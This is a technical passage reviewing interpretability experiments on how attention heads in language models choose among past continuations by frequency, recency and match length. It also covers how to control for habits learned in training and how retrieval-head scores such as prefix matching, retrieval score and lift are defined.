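
### Varying the count

In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) varied how often a continuation had occurred. They took sentences made of random tokens, kept two tokens fixed, and repeated each sentence 20 times, replacing all the other tokens with new random ones each time. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, their probability in LLaMA models rose from near zero to about 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to only about 0.2, and the number of tokens between them made little difference.

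The output responds to repetition, but a head that simply splits its attention among matches wouldn't produce this curve. The first fixed token has only one adjacent continuation, so that continuation's share of the matches is 100% after both one repetition and twenty. Something else must change with the count. One possible cause is the beginning-of-sequence term in the estimator that D'Angelo and colleagues derived, which takes a smaller share of the attention as matches accumulate. Other parts of the model may also respond to the whole text becoming more repetitive. The result for separated tokens also shows that a token's probability can rise even if it never directly followed the other token. The repeated continuation was also always the most recent one, so the design can't separate frequency from recency.

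### Varying the distance

In the blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, Farrell kept the counts equal and moved one occurrence. The inputs had 13 positions, numbered from 0, with a beginning-of-sequence token in front. A stood at position 2 with B after it, and again at position 12, the end. A third A, with C after it, stood somewhere in between:

| Position of the middle A | Position of C | Distance from the middle A to the end |
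|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 2 |

Random tokens filled the remaining places, and Farrell averaged 2,000 samples for each row. B and C had each followed A once, and both matches were one token long, so neither frequency nor match length favored one over the other.

In a two-layer attention-only model, B and C were about equally likely in the first four rows. Once the middle A came within four tokens of the end, the probability of C rose considerably, while that of B stayed about the same. The model's induction head also gave C more attention the closer it was. (The last row is slightly suspect, because its input ends in A, C, A, and an alternating pattern could favour C for other reasons.)

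Farrell then looked for the cause. The head favoured later positions even in sequences of 48 random tokens, which gave it nothing to retrieve. The trend remained when Farrell removed the positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position, and also when Farrell removed almost any seven of the eight first-layer heads. Farrell tentatively suggests that most first-layer heads average over all the tokens so far, and an average of unrelated vectors gets shorter as more are included. The average of two unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.71, and the average of fifty has a length of about 0.14. A head could therefore have a recency bias that was neither designed nor specifically rewarded in training. Farrell leaves open how much this matters in more complex text.

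The bias in this small model is slight and changes the output only at short range, but that may not be true of larger models. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, placed a repeated token at regular intervals among random tokens, with a different continuation each time, and averaged over 5,000 prompts. All seven models they tested gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed the repeated one. Mistral favoured the later continuations. Gemma favoured those in the middle when there were few repetitions and those near the end when there were many. Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model with no attention heads, favoured the earliest. So no single correction for recency will work for every model, and an output that tracks past continuations is not enough to show that attention heads produced it.

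### Setting count against recency

In the designs so far, frequency and recency never favor different continuations. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) uses coin flips to make them do so. Its prompts list results in the form "it landed on heads, then on tails", so the word "on" recurs with two possible continuations. In one experiment, the first 50 flips came up heads with probability 0.75 and the next 50 with probability 0.25. About half of all the flips were therefore heads, so a model that counts them all equally should predict heads about half the time, while one that follows recent flips should predict heads much less often.

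The researchers fitted each model's predictions with a discounted count of past flips. Each new flip multiplies the running totals for heads and tails by a discount $\gamma$, then adds one to the total for the side that came up. A $\gamma$ of 1 is ordinary counting. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was below 1 for all eight models, ranging from 0.31 to 0.91. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.88, so a result five flips older than the latest has a little over half its weight. For OLMoE it was 0.33, which gives the older result less than 1% of the latest's weight. In the earlier formula for a head's attention, $\gamma$ corresponds to $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per token of distance and $d$ is the number of tokens from one flip to the next.

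This suggests that the models do something between counting and following the latest result. But every model the researchers tested favoured heads before seeing any flips, and the models' training text contains plenty about streaks and luck, which could also bias their predictions. Using random tokens instead of coin flips avoids most of these biases.

### Varying the match length

For match length, Farrell used histories of the form A X B … C X D … A X in *Induction head circuits for longer sequences*. Both B and D have followed X, but only B's occurrence also matches on the token before X. Replacing X with a longer run of tokens lengthens both matches while keeping B's one token longer than D's. The averages below come from the same kind of two-layer model, over 1,000 random sequences per row:

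| Match for B | Match for D | Probability of B | Probability of D | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.001 | 6.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.047 | 0.049 | −0.14 |

An extra matching token has less effect the further back it lies, and by the fifth it has none. In the soft context-matching estimator, this means the bonuses $\beta_r$ shrink as $r$ grows. Farrell attributes this limit to a first-layer head that spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens and so can't mark a position with information about earlier tokens. D always came after B, so the model's recency bias favored D. Reversing the order in the two-against-one case slightly raised the probability of B.

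It's safer to compute $D$ for each input and then average than to calculate it from average probabilities, because a few inputs with high probabilities can dominate those averages. In the second row of the table, the ratio of the average probabilities is 5, whose logarithm is 1.6, but the mean logit difference is 2.65.

Bajaj and colleagues tested match length against distance in the second experiment of *Beyond Semantics*. Each prompt contained five three-token episodes about 200 random tokens apart. The middle token was always the same, while the first and last were unique to the episode. The prompt ended with the first two tokens of one episode, which gave that episode a two-token match and the other four a one-token match. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the correct last token the highest probability in most positions, so a longer match usually outweighed a more recent one. The last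 tokens of the other episodes often had smaller probability peaks, as expected if partial matches also count. Each continuation occurred only once, so the experiment did not test the effect of frequency. The preceding context is also decisive in sequences built from reordered chunks, such as those in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

### What each control removes

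The control in induction strength shuffles the history, which keeps every token but loses the information about which token followed which. Comparing against it therefore removes the effects of B's general popularity and of B appearing anywhere in the history. The shuffle can put B after A again by chance, so this needs to be checked. Shuffling also can't show which occurrence of A followed by B mattered, because it breaks up all of them at once.

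Deletion tests the occurrences one at a time. The experimenter replaces the A before one B with a random token and leaves the B in place, which keeps the history length and all distances the same. The resulting change in $D$ measures that occurrence's contribution. If B followed A three times and C followed it twice, and the model weights all occurrences equally, deleting any one of B's occurrences lowers B's share from 0.60 to 0.50. If the model uses only the latest occurrence, deleting any earlier one changes nothing.

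Swapping the continuations of two occurrences can change B, B, B, C to B, B, C, B. Every count stays the same, but the latest continuation is now B instead of C. Any change in $D$ must come from position, and averaging over all possible orders cancels this effect.

Even then, the model may favor B over C regardless of context. Reversing which continuation is frequent, by replacing every B with C and every C with B, removes this preference. Suppose $D$ is 1.9 when B occurs three times and −0.3 when C does. Half the difference, 1.1, is the effect of the arrangement, and half the sum, 0.8, is the preference for B. A researcher who ran only the first version would attribute all 1.9 to frequency. Reversal doesn't remove the effect of position, because the frequent continuation still occupies the same places, so it has to be combined with swapping.

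None of the last three controls accounts for a model that favours whichever token has appeared most often overall. Doing so would help the model predict real text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a 1,024-token window, the more likely it was to appear again. Balancing the total counts of the candidate tokens controls for this. If B follows A three times and C follows A twice, the history needs one more C, placed after a token other than A.

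### How much natural text offers to retrieve

A model that retrieves well on random tokens may have few chances to do so in prose. Aoyama and colleagues define two quantities that measure those chances. Frequency is the share of tokens in a text that have already occurred in it. Reliability is how often such a repeated token is followed by something that has followed it before:

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{repeated tokens}}{\text{all tokens}} \qquad\qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\text{repeated pairs}}{\text{repeated tokens}}$$

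Their example is the sequence A B C D E F A B E F. The last four of its ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two adjacent pairs, A B and E F, occur a second time, so the reliability is 2/4, or 0.5. "Frequency" here describes a whole text, not which continuation of A is the most frequent. Godey and Artzi measured frequency in this sense when they found that 60% of tokens were repeats within 4,000 tokens of web text.

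Multiplying the two gives the share of positions where the text completes a pair that appeared earlier, which is 0.2 in the example. A rule that copies what followed an exact match of the current token can't be right more often than this. It will usually be right less often, because it also has to choose the correct continuation when there have been several. Reliability doesn't indicate which one to choose, because "Reed", "Cole" and "Shaw" would each count as completing a repeated pair if they came next in the captain's passage.

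The possible gain is even smaller because many repeated pairs, such as "of the", can be predicted from training alone. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports that in novels, copying from the occurrence that Mistral's best reader heads attend to is possible at 10–20% of positions. At those positions, copying agrees with the model's top prediction 47–62% of the time, but it adds only about 1.6 percentage points of agreement to a simple text-based predictor.

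Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on sequences with set values of frequency and reliability. When reliability was 0.1, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred. Overall, head strength was more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency.

Both quantities rise with the length of the text, so results from different context lengths aren't directly comparable. In prose, the useful test positions are those where the current token has had at least two continuations and the most frequent isn't the latest. There may be few of these positions, and averaging over all positions would hide any effect there.

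### A grid to run

The designs above combine into a small experiment. In each history, A occurs five times before the end. B follows it three times and C twice, in one of four orders, and random tokens fill the gaps. An extra C elsewhere in the history makes the total counts of B and C equal. The table lists the continuation each rule selects, and its last two columns give B's share of the weight. "Fading" means that each occurrence has half the weight of the one after it ($\gamma = 0.5$).

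| Order, oldest first | Most frequent | Most recent | First | Longest match | Longest match, with X added | Even split | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B C B C B | B | B | B | tie | C | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B B C B C | B | C | B | tie | C | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| C B C B B | B | B | C | tie | C | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| C B B B C | B | C | C | tie | C | 0.60 | 0.45 |

For the column with X added, the experimenter puts the same token X before the final A and before one earlier A that leads to C. This gives C the only two-token match without changing the other rules' predictions. The experimenter then runs each history again with B and C swapped to remove any preference between the two tokens, for a total of 16 histories per draw of random tokens. Using the same filler in all 16 reduces noise.

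The last row is the most informative because only frequency favours B, while the first and latest occurrences both favour C. A fading count is higher for B than for C there if $\gamma$ is above about 0.58. If the models' discounts for coin flips carry over to random tokens, this count would predict B for Llama-3.1-8B and C for OLMoE.

With X added, the longest-match rule always selects C, while the soft context-matching estimator gives a graded answer. Let $w$ be the factor by which the second matching token multiplies an occurrence's weight. B has a weight of 3 and C has a weight of $1 + w$, so B's share is $3/(4+w)$, which is 0.43 at $w = 3$. B has the larger share when $w < 2$, and C does when $w > 2$. Comparing $D$ with and without X shows how strongly match length affects the preference between B and C.

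The expected effects are small, which is one reason to use thousands of samples, as Farrell and Bajaj did. If a single head with a gain of 2.2 produced the whole preference, an even split would give a $D$ of $2.2 \times (0.60 - 0.40)$, or 0.44 nats. The individual values of $D$ are also useful, because they would cluster near 0.44 for an even split but near 2.2 and −2.2 for a head that attends to one occurrence at random. Several such heads acting independently would blur the two clusters together.

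Changing the counts can distinguish a head that favors only the most frequent continuation from one that weights continuations in proportion to their frequency. As B's count rises from one to four out of five occurrences, a proportional head with the same gain would take $D$ through −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, while a rule that always selects the most frequent continuation would jump from one extreme to the other between two and three. Doubling every count, from three against two to six against four, leaves the shares unchanged, so if $D$ grows, the output depends on the number of occurrences as well as the proportions.

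The table has no column for the content rule because the rule can't be applied to random tokens. Testing it requires real sentences, where patterns the model learned in training also affect its predictions.

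## Separating the prompt's history from habits learned in training

If "United" has been followed by "States" four times and by "Airlines" once in a news article, a model that predicts "States" after the next "United" may be copying the more frequent continuation. But it would probably also predict "States" after "United" alone, out of habit learned in training. With real words, the prompt's history and the training usually favor the same continuation, because a continuation that is common in one document tends to be common in the training text. To attribute the prediction to the history, a researcher has to know what the model would have predicted without it.

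### Bigrams and skip-trigrams

The simplest habit is a stored bigram, a pair of tokens in which the first makes the second more likely in any text, as "Barack" does for "Obama". The direct path from embedding to unembedding stores some bigrams, and Elhage and colleagues found that these are often pairs that no general rule of grammar covers.

Larger models store most of their bigrams outside the attention layers. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes up to a billion parameters. They searched each model for a small set of weights that could reproduce plain bigram predictions with nearly all the other weights set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough at every size, and the largest share was in the first MLP layer, which can't look back at earlier tokens. Removing these weights from the full model badly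 damaged its predictions, so the fully trained model still relies on them. In the largest Pythia model tested, attention layers held about 18% of the bigram weights, mostly in the value and output matrices. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, also found that MLPs tend to learn bigrams while attention layers concentrate on the context, though the division isn't strict.

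Skip-trigrams are easier to mistake for retrieval because they involve attention. A skip-trigram has the form "A … B C": at B, a head attends back to A and raises the logit of C. One that Elhage and colleagues found is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in "Knesset". In a one-layer model, position $j$ contributes

$$A_{ij}\,\big(W_U\, W_{OV}\, e(t_j)\big)_v$$

to the logit of $v$. The second factor depends only on the attended token. Once training has set the weights, "Israel" raises the same list of next tokens in every text, and the attention weight only scales the list. This produces characteristic errors. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because "keep" brings "mind" and "bay" with it whichever preposition comes last.

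An attention head can read from a relevant earlier word and make a sensible continuation, such as "Knesset", more likely even if that continuation appears nowhere in the prompt. This still looks like retrieval on an attention map.

A skip-trigram can even respond to counts. Suppose a head divides its attention between $n$ copies of "Israel", each with score $s$, and an attention sink with score $b$. The total weight on "Israel" is

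$$\frac{n\,e^{s}}{n\,e^{s} + e^{b}} = \frac{n}{n + e^{\,b-s}}$$

If the sink's score is 5 higher than that of "Israel", one copy of "Israel" gets 0.7% of the attention and three copies get 2.0%, so the boost to "nes" nearly triples. If "Israel" outscores the sink by 10, one copy gets almost all the attention and further copies have little effect. In the first case, the boost grows with the number of times "Israel" has occurred, even though the head hasn't retrieved any of the tokens that followed it. Changing the tokens after each "Israel" would distinguish this from retrieval, because the boost to "nes" would stay about the same.

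### Which stored weights matter

If the weights store these habits, it should be possible to identify them there and correct for them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why this is hard even in a very small model. They trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, leaving out normalisation so that the model splits exactly into separate paths. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million "virtual weights", which are direct links between tokens, positions, output logits and interpretable features that stand in for the MLP.

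Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". Three paths lead to the output. The direct path boosts "Mrs" most, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but "E" wins because all three also boost it fairly strongly. The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers call this an interference weight. Such weights arise because the model packs more associations into the residual stream than its dimensions can keep apart, and some of the resulting links are useless or harmful.

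To find the weights that matter, they measured each one's effectiveness, an estimate of how far it moves the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of $v$, this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,s^2\, p_v (1-p_v)\,\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source, $p_v$ is the probability the model gives to $v$, and the average runs over the training text. For a weight that passes through a head, $s$ is the head's total attention to the source token over all its positions, the same sum that let the "Israel" pattern respond to counts. A large weight scores low when its target is never a plausible next token in the places where its source occurs. By this measure "utions" falls about a thousandfold below the leading weights from "IN", and the top two become "T" and "E".

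Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while removing weights in order of raw size raised it far more. The most effective weights nearly always improved the predictions, but those further down the ranking were a mix of helpful and harmful. So a list of the largest stored continuations of "Mr" would be a poor guide to what a model predicts after "Mr". The researchers acknowledge that the better measures also scale badly to large models, so the remaining option is to run the model and look at its output.

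### Matching predictions with training-text counts

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares a model's output with counts from its training text. Each rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and keeps each one, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard. The rule then predicts the next token from what followed every match in the training text. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, and another counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". With seven tokens of context, there are 378 distinct rules.

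Choosing the best rule for each prediction matched the models' predictions 79% of the time on TinyStories (a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4) and 68% on Wikipedia. The models' predictions matched the actual text less often, at 70% and 55%. A single rule fixed in advance, which uses the longest recent context that occurs in the training text, matched the models' predictions only 57% of the time on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. Nguyen says that the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them.

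A rule can also match a prediction that the model copied from its input, so agreement between the rule and the model does not show whether a head retrieved the token. The rules use at most the previous seven tokens, which leaves out most of the prompt's history. The informative positions are those where that history and the training text favour different tokens, and an average over all positions gives little information about them.

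### Removing the stored preference

A simple model makes it easier to see what a control has to remove. In the two-layer transformer constructed in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, the logit of $v$ is the sum of a term $r_v$ from the induction head and the logarithm of $\pi(v \mid t_i)$, the probability of $v$ after the current token in the training text. If A has led to both B and C, the model's preference for B is then

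$$D = (r_B - r_C) + \ln\frac{\pi(B \mid A)}{\pi(C \mid A)}$$

Only the first term comes from the prompt's history. If "States" follows "United" 50 times as often as "Airlines" does in training, the second term is 3.9 nats. That is about nine times the 0.44 nats expected earlier from an even split over three occurrences against two.

Using random token pairs is the usual way to remove the second term. The constructed model gives all pairs that never occurred in training the same small probability, so the term is zero. Trained models are less uniform, as the weight from "IN" to "utions" shows, so it takes many pairs, with B and C swapped, to average out the differences. A more serious problem is that a head may treat random tokens differently from words. When Bietti and colleagues used the same trigger characters in every training sequence, the induction head became active only after those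 characters. A head that had learned to copy after titles such as "Mr" could therefore appear inactive on random tokens. Rare but real pairs are a compromise, although models learn them less consistently. Nguyen trained five models on the same text in different orders, and their predictions tended to differ more after rare contexts.

A bolder option is to make the prompt's history contradict the training text, with "Airlines" after "United" four times and "States" once. If the model now prefers "Airlines", a stored bigram can't be the reason. If it still prefers "States", the result is hard to interpret, because the history might have raised "Airlines" by 3 nats, which isn't enough to overcome a learned preference of 3.9 nats for "States". Recording the logits is therefore better than counting which token the model prefers.

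To separate the history's effect from a trained habit, the experimenter runs the final tokens without the history, calls the preference there $D_0$, and reports $D - D_0$. If $D_0$ is −3.9 and $D$ is −0.9, the history has moved the preference by 3.0 nats towards "Airlines". This removes the habit exactly in the constructed model, but $D_0$ is an imperfect measurement in a real model, because models rarely have to predict from a single token in training. Nguyen found that an ordinary model's predictions from one token were much further from the bigram counts than those of a model trained with only one token of context. The difference $D - D_0$ also includes the effect of topic, since an article about airports makes "Airlines" more likely without any retrieval. A shuffled history keeps the topic words, so it's often a better baseline than no history.

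The experimenter can also choose B and C to be equally common after A in the training text, such as two surnames after "Mr". This requires access to the training text, which few developers publish, and leaves fewer words to test. It also equalises only the statistic used for matching, so two surnames that are equally common after "Mr" may still differ in frequency after "thanked Mr" or in stories that include a captain. Matching on $D_0$ doesn't require the training text but has the same problems as the history-free prompt.

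None of these controls is enough alone. One way to combine them is to keep pairs with a wide range of stored preferences and fit

$$D = a\,D_0 + c\,(f_B - f_C)$$

where $f_B$ and $f_C$ are the shares of past occurrences that led to B and C. If $a$ is close to 1, the two sources simply add, and $c$ measures the pull of frequency in the history. If $a$ is well below 1, the history partly displaces the habit, and subtracting $D_0$ would give the wrong answer.

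### Facts against copies

The largest test of the contradiction design used facts. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model answers "Google" if it copies from the prompt and "Apple" if it recalls the fact from training. They concluded that most of the information about both answers reaches the final position through attention layers, and that the heads favouring the fact lower the copied token's score rather than raising the true one's.

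Two teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the study in 2025: Campregher, Chen and colleagues, in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, and Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The basic result held in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 favored the copied word over the factual one about 95% of the time. Two late heads in GPT-2 attend to "Google" and lower its logit. When Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of factual answers rose from 5% to 46%. Campregher and colleagues found that doing the same to random heads in the same layers mostly left the copying in place.

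These heads apparently suppress copying in general, whether the copied statement is true or false, rather than serve factual recall. When Campregher and colleagues put the true answer in the history, so that copying and recall agreed, strengthening these heads made GPT-2 *less* likely to give that answer. The true answer's share fell below 70% when they multiplied the attention by ten.

In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject itself contained the factual answer, as "Honda Aviator" contains "Honda". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the factual answer in 71% of these cases and in only 23% of the others. Much of what looked like recall from training may therefore have been copying from a different place in the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues also ran the prompts without the "Redefine" sentence, as a history-free control. GPT-2's first choice was the factual answer, the supposed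 habit, for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although the original study had described its data as filtered for this.

Copying depended heavily on exact repetition. When Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 gave the factual answer about 50% of the time, with no change to any head. Campregher and colleagues varied the wording of both sentences and found the most copying when the two had the same form. When both sentences began with "Consider", GPT-2 gave the factual answer 45 times in 10,000, compared with 2,186 when only the first began with it. The instruction seems to have mattered little, since replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" produced slightly more copying of the false statement. This looks more like an effect of match length than of the model using a new definition.

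The results also varied by model and subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model's heads are less specialised or their method missed the important ones. Two heads in Pythia-6.9B had almost no effect on average, but they favoured the copy for some kinds of answer and the fact for others. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that half of the top-ranked "context heads" in one type of conflict acted as "memory heads" in another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) takes this to mean that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either context or memory.

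A head that copies "Google" over "Apple" may therefore behave differently after "Mr". The "Redefine" sentence also supplies only one continuation to copy, so these experiments test whether the prompt's history can override a habit learned in training. They don't show which continuation a head would copy if the history contained several.

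## Measuring where a head reads

The logits combine the effects of every component in a model, but each head has its own attention weights. To measure where a head reads, a researcher picks a set of positions, adds up the head's attention weights on them, and compares the total with a baseline. Published scores use different positions and baselines. Their designers mostly wanted to find heads that retrieve at all, so the scores need adapting to show which of several continuations a head attends to most.

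### Prefix matching

Olsson and colleagues scored heads on the repeated random sequence from their definition of an induction head. They drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeated the sequence four times and put a start-of-sequence token in front. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention from each token to the tokens that followed it in earlier copies. If $P$ is the length of the sequence and $k$ is the number of copies to look back, the score is

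$$\text{prefix matching} = \underset{i,\,k}{\text{mean}}\;\, A_{i,\;i-kP+1}$$

averaged over ten sequences. The $+1$ is easy to get wrong. In their step-by-step description, Olsson and colleagues give the target as the token that *preceded* the earlier copy, although their definition makes clear that they mean the token induction would predict next. Anyone who codes the description literally will measure attention two positions too early.

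Averaging the score over individual attention weights also limits it to 0.5 when the sequence appears four times. Each token has one earlier continuation in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth. A head that puts all its attention on past continuations therefore spreads three units of attention over six weights and scores 0.5. It scores the same whether it splits its attention evenly or attends only to the latest occurrence, so the score doesn't measure which occurrence gets the most attention. Repeating the sequence only once raises the maximum to 1 but leaves just one earlier occurrence to attend to.

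Olsson and colleagues note that without a start token, some heads that match prefixes in real text scored anomalously low on the test sequences. These heads probably use the start token as a sink. In models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that match prefixes well but reduce the logit of the token they read, so a high prefix-matching score doesn't imply copying.

### The continuation or the earlier copy

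When "Mr" recurs after an earlier "Mr Reed", a head may attend to "Reed" or to the "Mr" before it. These positions are adjacent, so they look the same on a plot of a long text, but only "Reed" holds the continuation. "Reed" hadn't appeared yet at the earlier "Mr", so a head that reads there can pass on the context of that "Mr" or the model's prediction of what would follow, but not what actually followed.

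*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a model's own attention heads to search long documents, shows that it isn't safe to assume whether a head reads the earlier copy of a token or the continuation after it. In each model, the researchers selected the 16 heads whose attention from a question fell most heavily on the answer, then tested what those heads match. One test used 200 random tokens repeated once, where uniform attention would put about 0.003 on the continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the selected heads put 0.195 there on average, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected heads put only 0.009 on the continuation, less than the other heads did, but 0.153 on the earlier copy of the token.

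The other test used real questions. For each content word in a question that also occurred in the document, Ma and colleagues recorded the word's attention to its matches and to the positions right after them. Llama's selected heads put 8.99% of their attention right after the matches and Mistral's put 3.78%, against a chance level of about 0.05%. Qwen2.5's put 0.29% there and 7.01% on the matches. The researchers computed the document's keys in advance and ran each question without the document, which isn't how a model normally processes text. However, the random-token test used ordinary inputs and showed the same difference between Llama and Qwen2.5.

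These are group averages, and *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found heads of both kinds within Mistral-7B, so it makes sense to score both positions for every head. A head that reads earlier copies may still belong to a retrieval circuit if a later head uses its output to find the next position, but its attention can't show a preference among continuations.

### The retrieval score

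Much of the work on long documents uses a stricter test. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that the needle answers. At each step of the answer, they credited a head with copying a token if the position to which it gave the most attention lay in the needle and held the same token that the model was generating. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, then

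$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 trials per model, with three needles inserted at ten depths in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called heads that scored above 0.1 retrieval heads. In the models they tested, 3–6% of heads qualified and 45–73% scored zero. The strongest heads, including 12 in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, copied something in every trial, while weaker ones copied only certain parts of a needle.

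The score has no explicit baseline, but it hardly needs one for this task because a head is very unlikely to pick the right token among thousands by chance. The "most attention" rule is a bigger problem, because a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on a sink and 0.3 on the correct token scores zero, the same as a head that ignores the needle. Heads that read the earlier copy, like those in Qwen2.5, would also score close to zero. The rule also depends on the model's output, so a head that reads the right token gets no credit if the model generates something else.

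*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) still applies the rule, separately at each generated token, and finds that the heads doing the copying change as the answer proceeds. But the choice of rule affects which heads a researcher studies. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares a version that checks only whether the most-attended position falls in the needle with one that measures attention from the answer tokens back to the needle. The two sets of top heads overlapped by 47% in OLMo and by 22% in a Qwen model. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) adds that requiring exact copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text.

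Adding up attention avoids the all-or-nothing rule, but the baseline then matters a lot. Ma and colleagues tested documents that held the answers to eight questions. When all eight answers were in sentences of the same form, the text their heads selected for one question contained the answer to any other question as often as the correct answer. The heads were selecting text that looked like an answer, whatever the question was. When the questions were about ordinary paragraphs in 32,000-token documents, the selected text contained the correct answer every time and another question's answer only 24% of the time.

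One remedy is to measure what a head does when there is nothing to look up. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, computes a head's attention $u$ from the question to the evidence, then repeats the measurement with an uninformative question on the same context and subtracts:

$$s_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(u_h^{(n)} - u_h^{(n,\varnothing)}\Big)$$

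The equivalent test for past continuations is to replace the final "Mr" with a token that doesn't occur in the history. If Reed, Shaw and Cole still attract as much attention as before, the head is attending to them because they are names, regardless of the match with "Mr".

### Lift

Attention on past continuations has to be large compared with something. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, compares it with uniform attention. With $J$ again the set of positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token, and $N_i$ the number of positions the head can see from $i$, the induction lift is

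$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in J} A_{ij}}{|J| / N_i}$$

Kim counts only positions where $J$ isn't empty. If a head can attend to 500 positions, and the five that follow an earlier occurrence receive 5% of its attention, the lift is 5.

Lift has a ceiling of $N_i/|J|$, which a head reaches when all its attention is on past continuations. With 800 positions, the ceiling is 800 if there is one match and 40 if there are 20, so lifts from different kinds of input are hard to compare. Kim trained models that use separate weights for storing context and for predicting the next token. The prediction heads had average lifts of 4.4 to 5.2 on ordinary text, while the strongest ones reached 122 to 824 on repeated random tokens. Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the difference, but the ceiling is also higher for random tokens because they have fewer earlier occurrences than common words in real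 text.

Uniform attention is a weak baseline for a head that mostly reads nearby tokens. Words cluster in real text, so past continuations tend to be close, and such a head will have a lift above 1 without matching anything. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* instead divides the attention on a position by the head's own average attention to positions at about the same distance, $\bar A(i-j)$:

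$$L_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\bar A(i-j)}$$

Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 positions, and on average puts 0.01 of its attention on a token 10 back and 0.0002 on a token 500 back. A past continuation 10 back that receives 0.01 has a lift of 10 over uniform attention but 1 over the distance baseline, because that is the average for any token at that distance. A past continuation 500 back that receives 0.002 has a lift of 2 over uniform attention and 10 over the distance baseline. Over many pairs, it's safer to sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, because a few tiny denominators could otherwise dominate the average.

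Correcting for distance removes the head's general preference for recent tokens, which is one of the rival rules. A researcher who reports only the corrected lift could therefore miss that a head nearly always reads the latest occurrence, so the baseline curve $\bar A$ belongs in the results too. Comparing the head with similar heads also helps. Kim chose control heads for ablations by matching them on how spread out their attention is, how far back they read, their weight on the first token and the size of their output.

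### Leaving out the sinks

In Mistral-7B, about 60% of all attention goes to sinks, and including them distorts nearly every score, especially distance-matched lift. Suppose the head from the last example also puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token of the text, and that token falls into the same group of 100 distances as the past continuation. The group's average then rises from 0.0002 to about 0.006, and the continuation's lift drops from 10 to 0.3, even though the head's attention to the continuation hasn't changed.

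*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* leaves out the start token, the first 64 positions, all newlines, and any position that takes more than 5% of the attention in the whole window. These exclusions are sensible for a survey of a whole model, but they can remove positions that matter here. Leaving out the first 64 positions removes many first occurrences, which makes the test less sensitive to heads that attend more to them. The 5% rule could remove a name that a head reads repeatedly. Leaving out all newlines probably discards some that heads read for their content, since only the first newline in Mistral-7B had the enormous internal vector typical of a sink.

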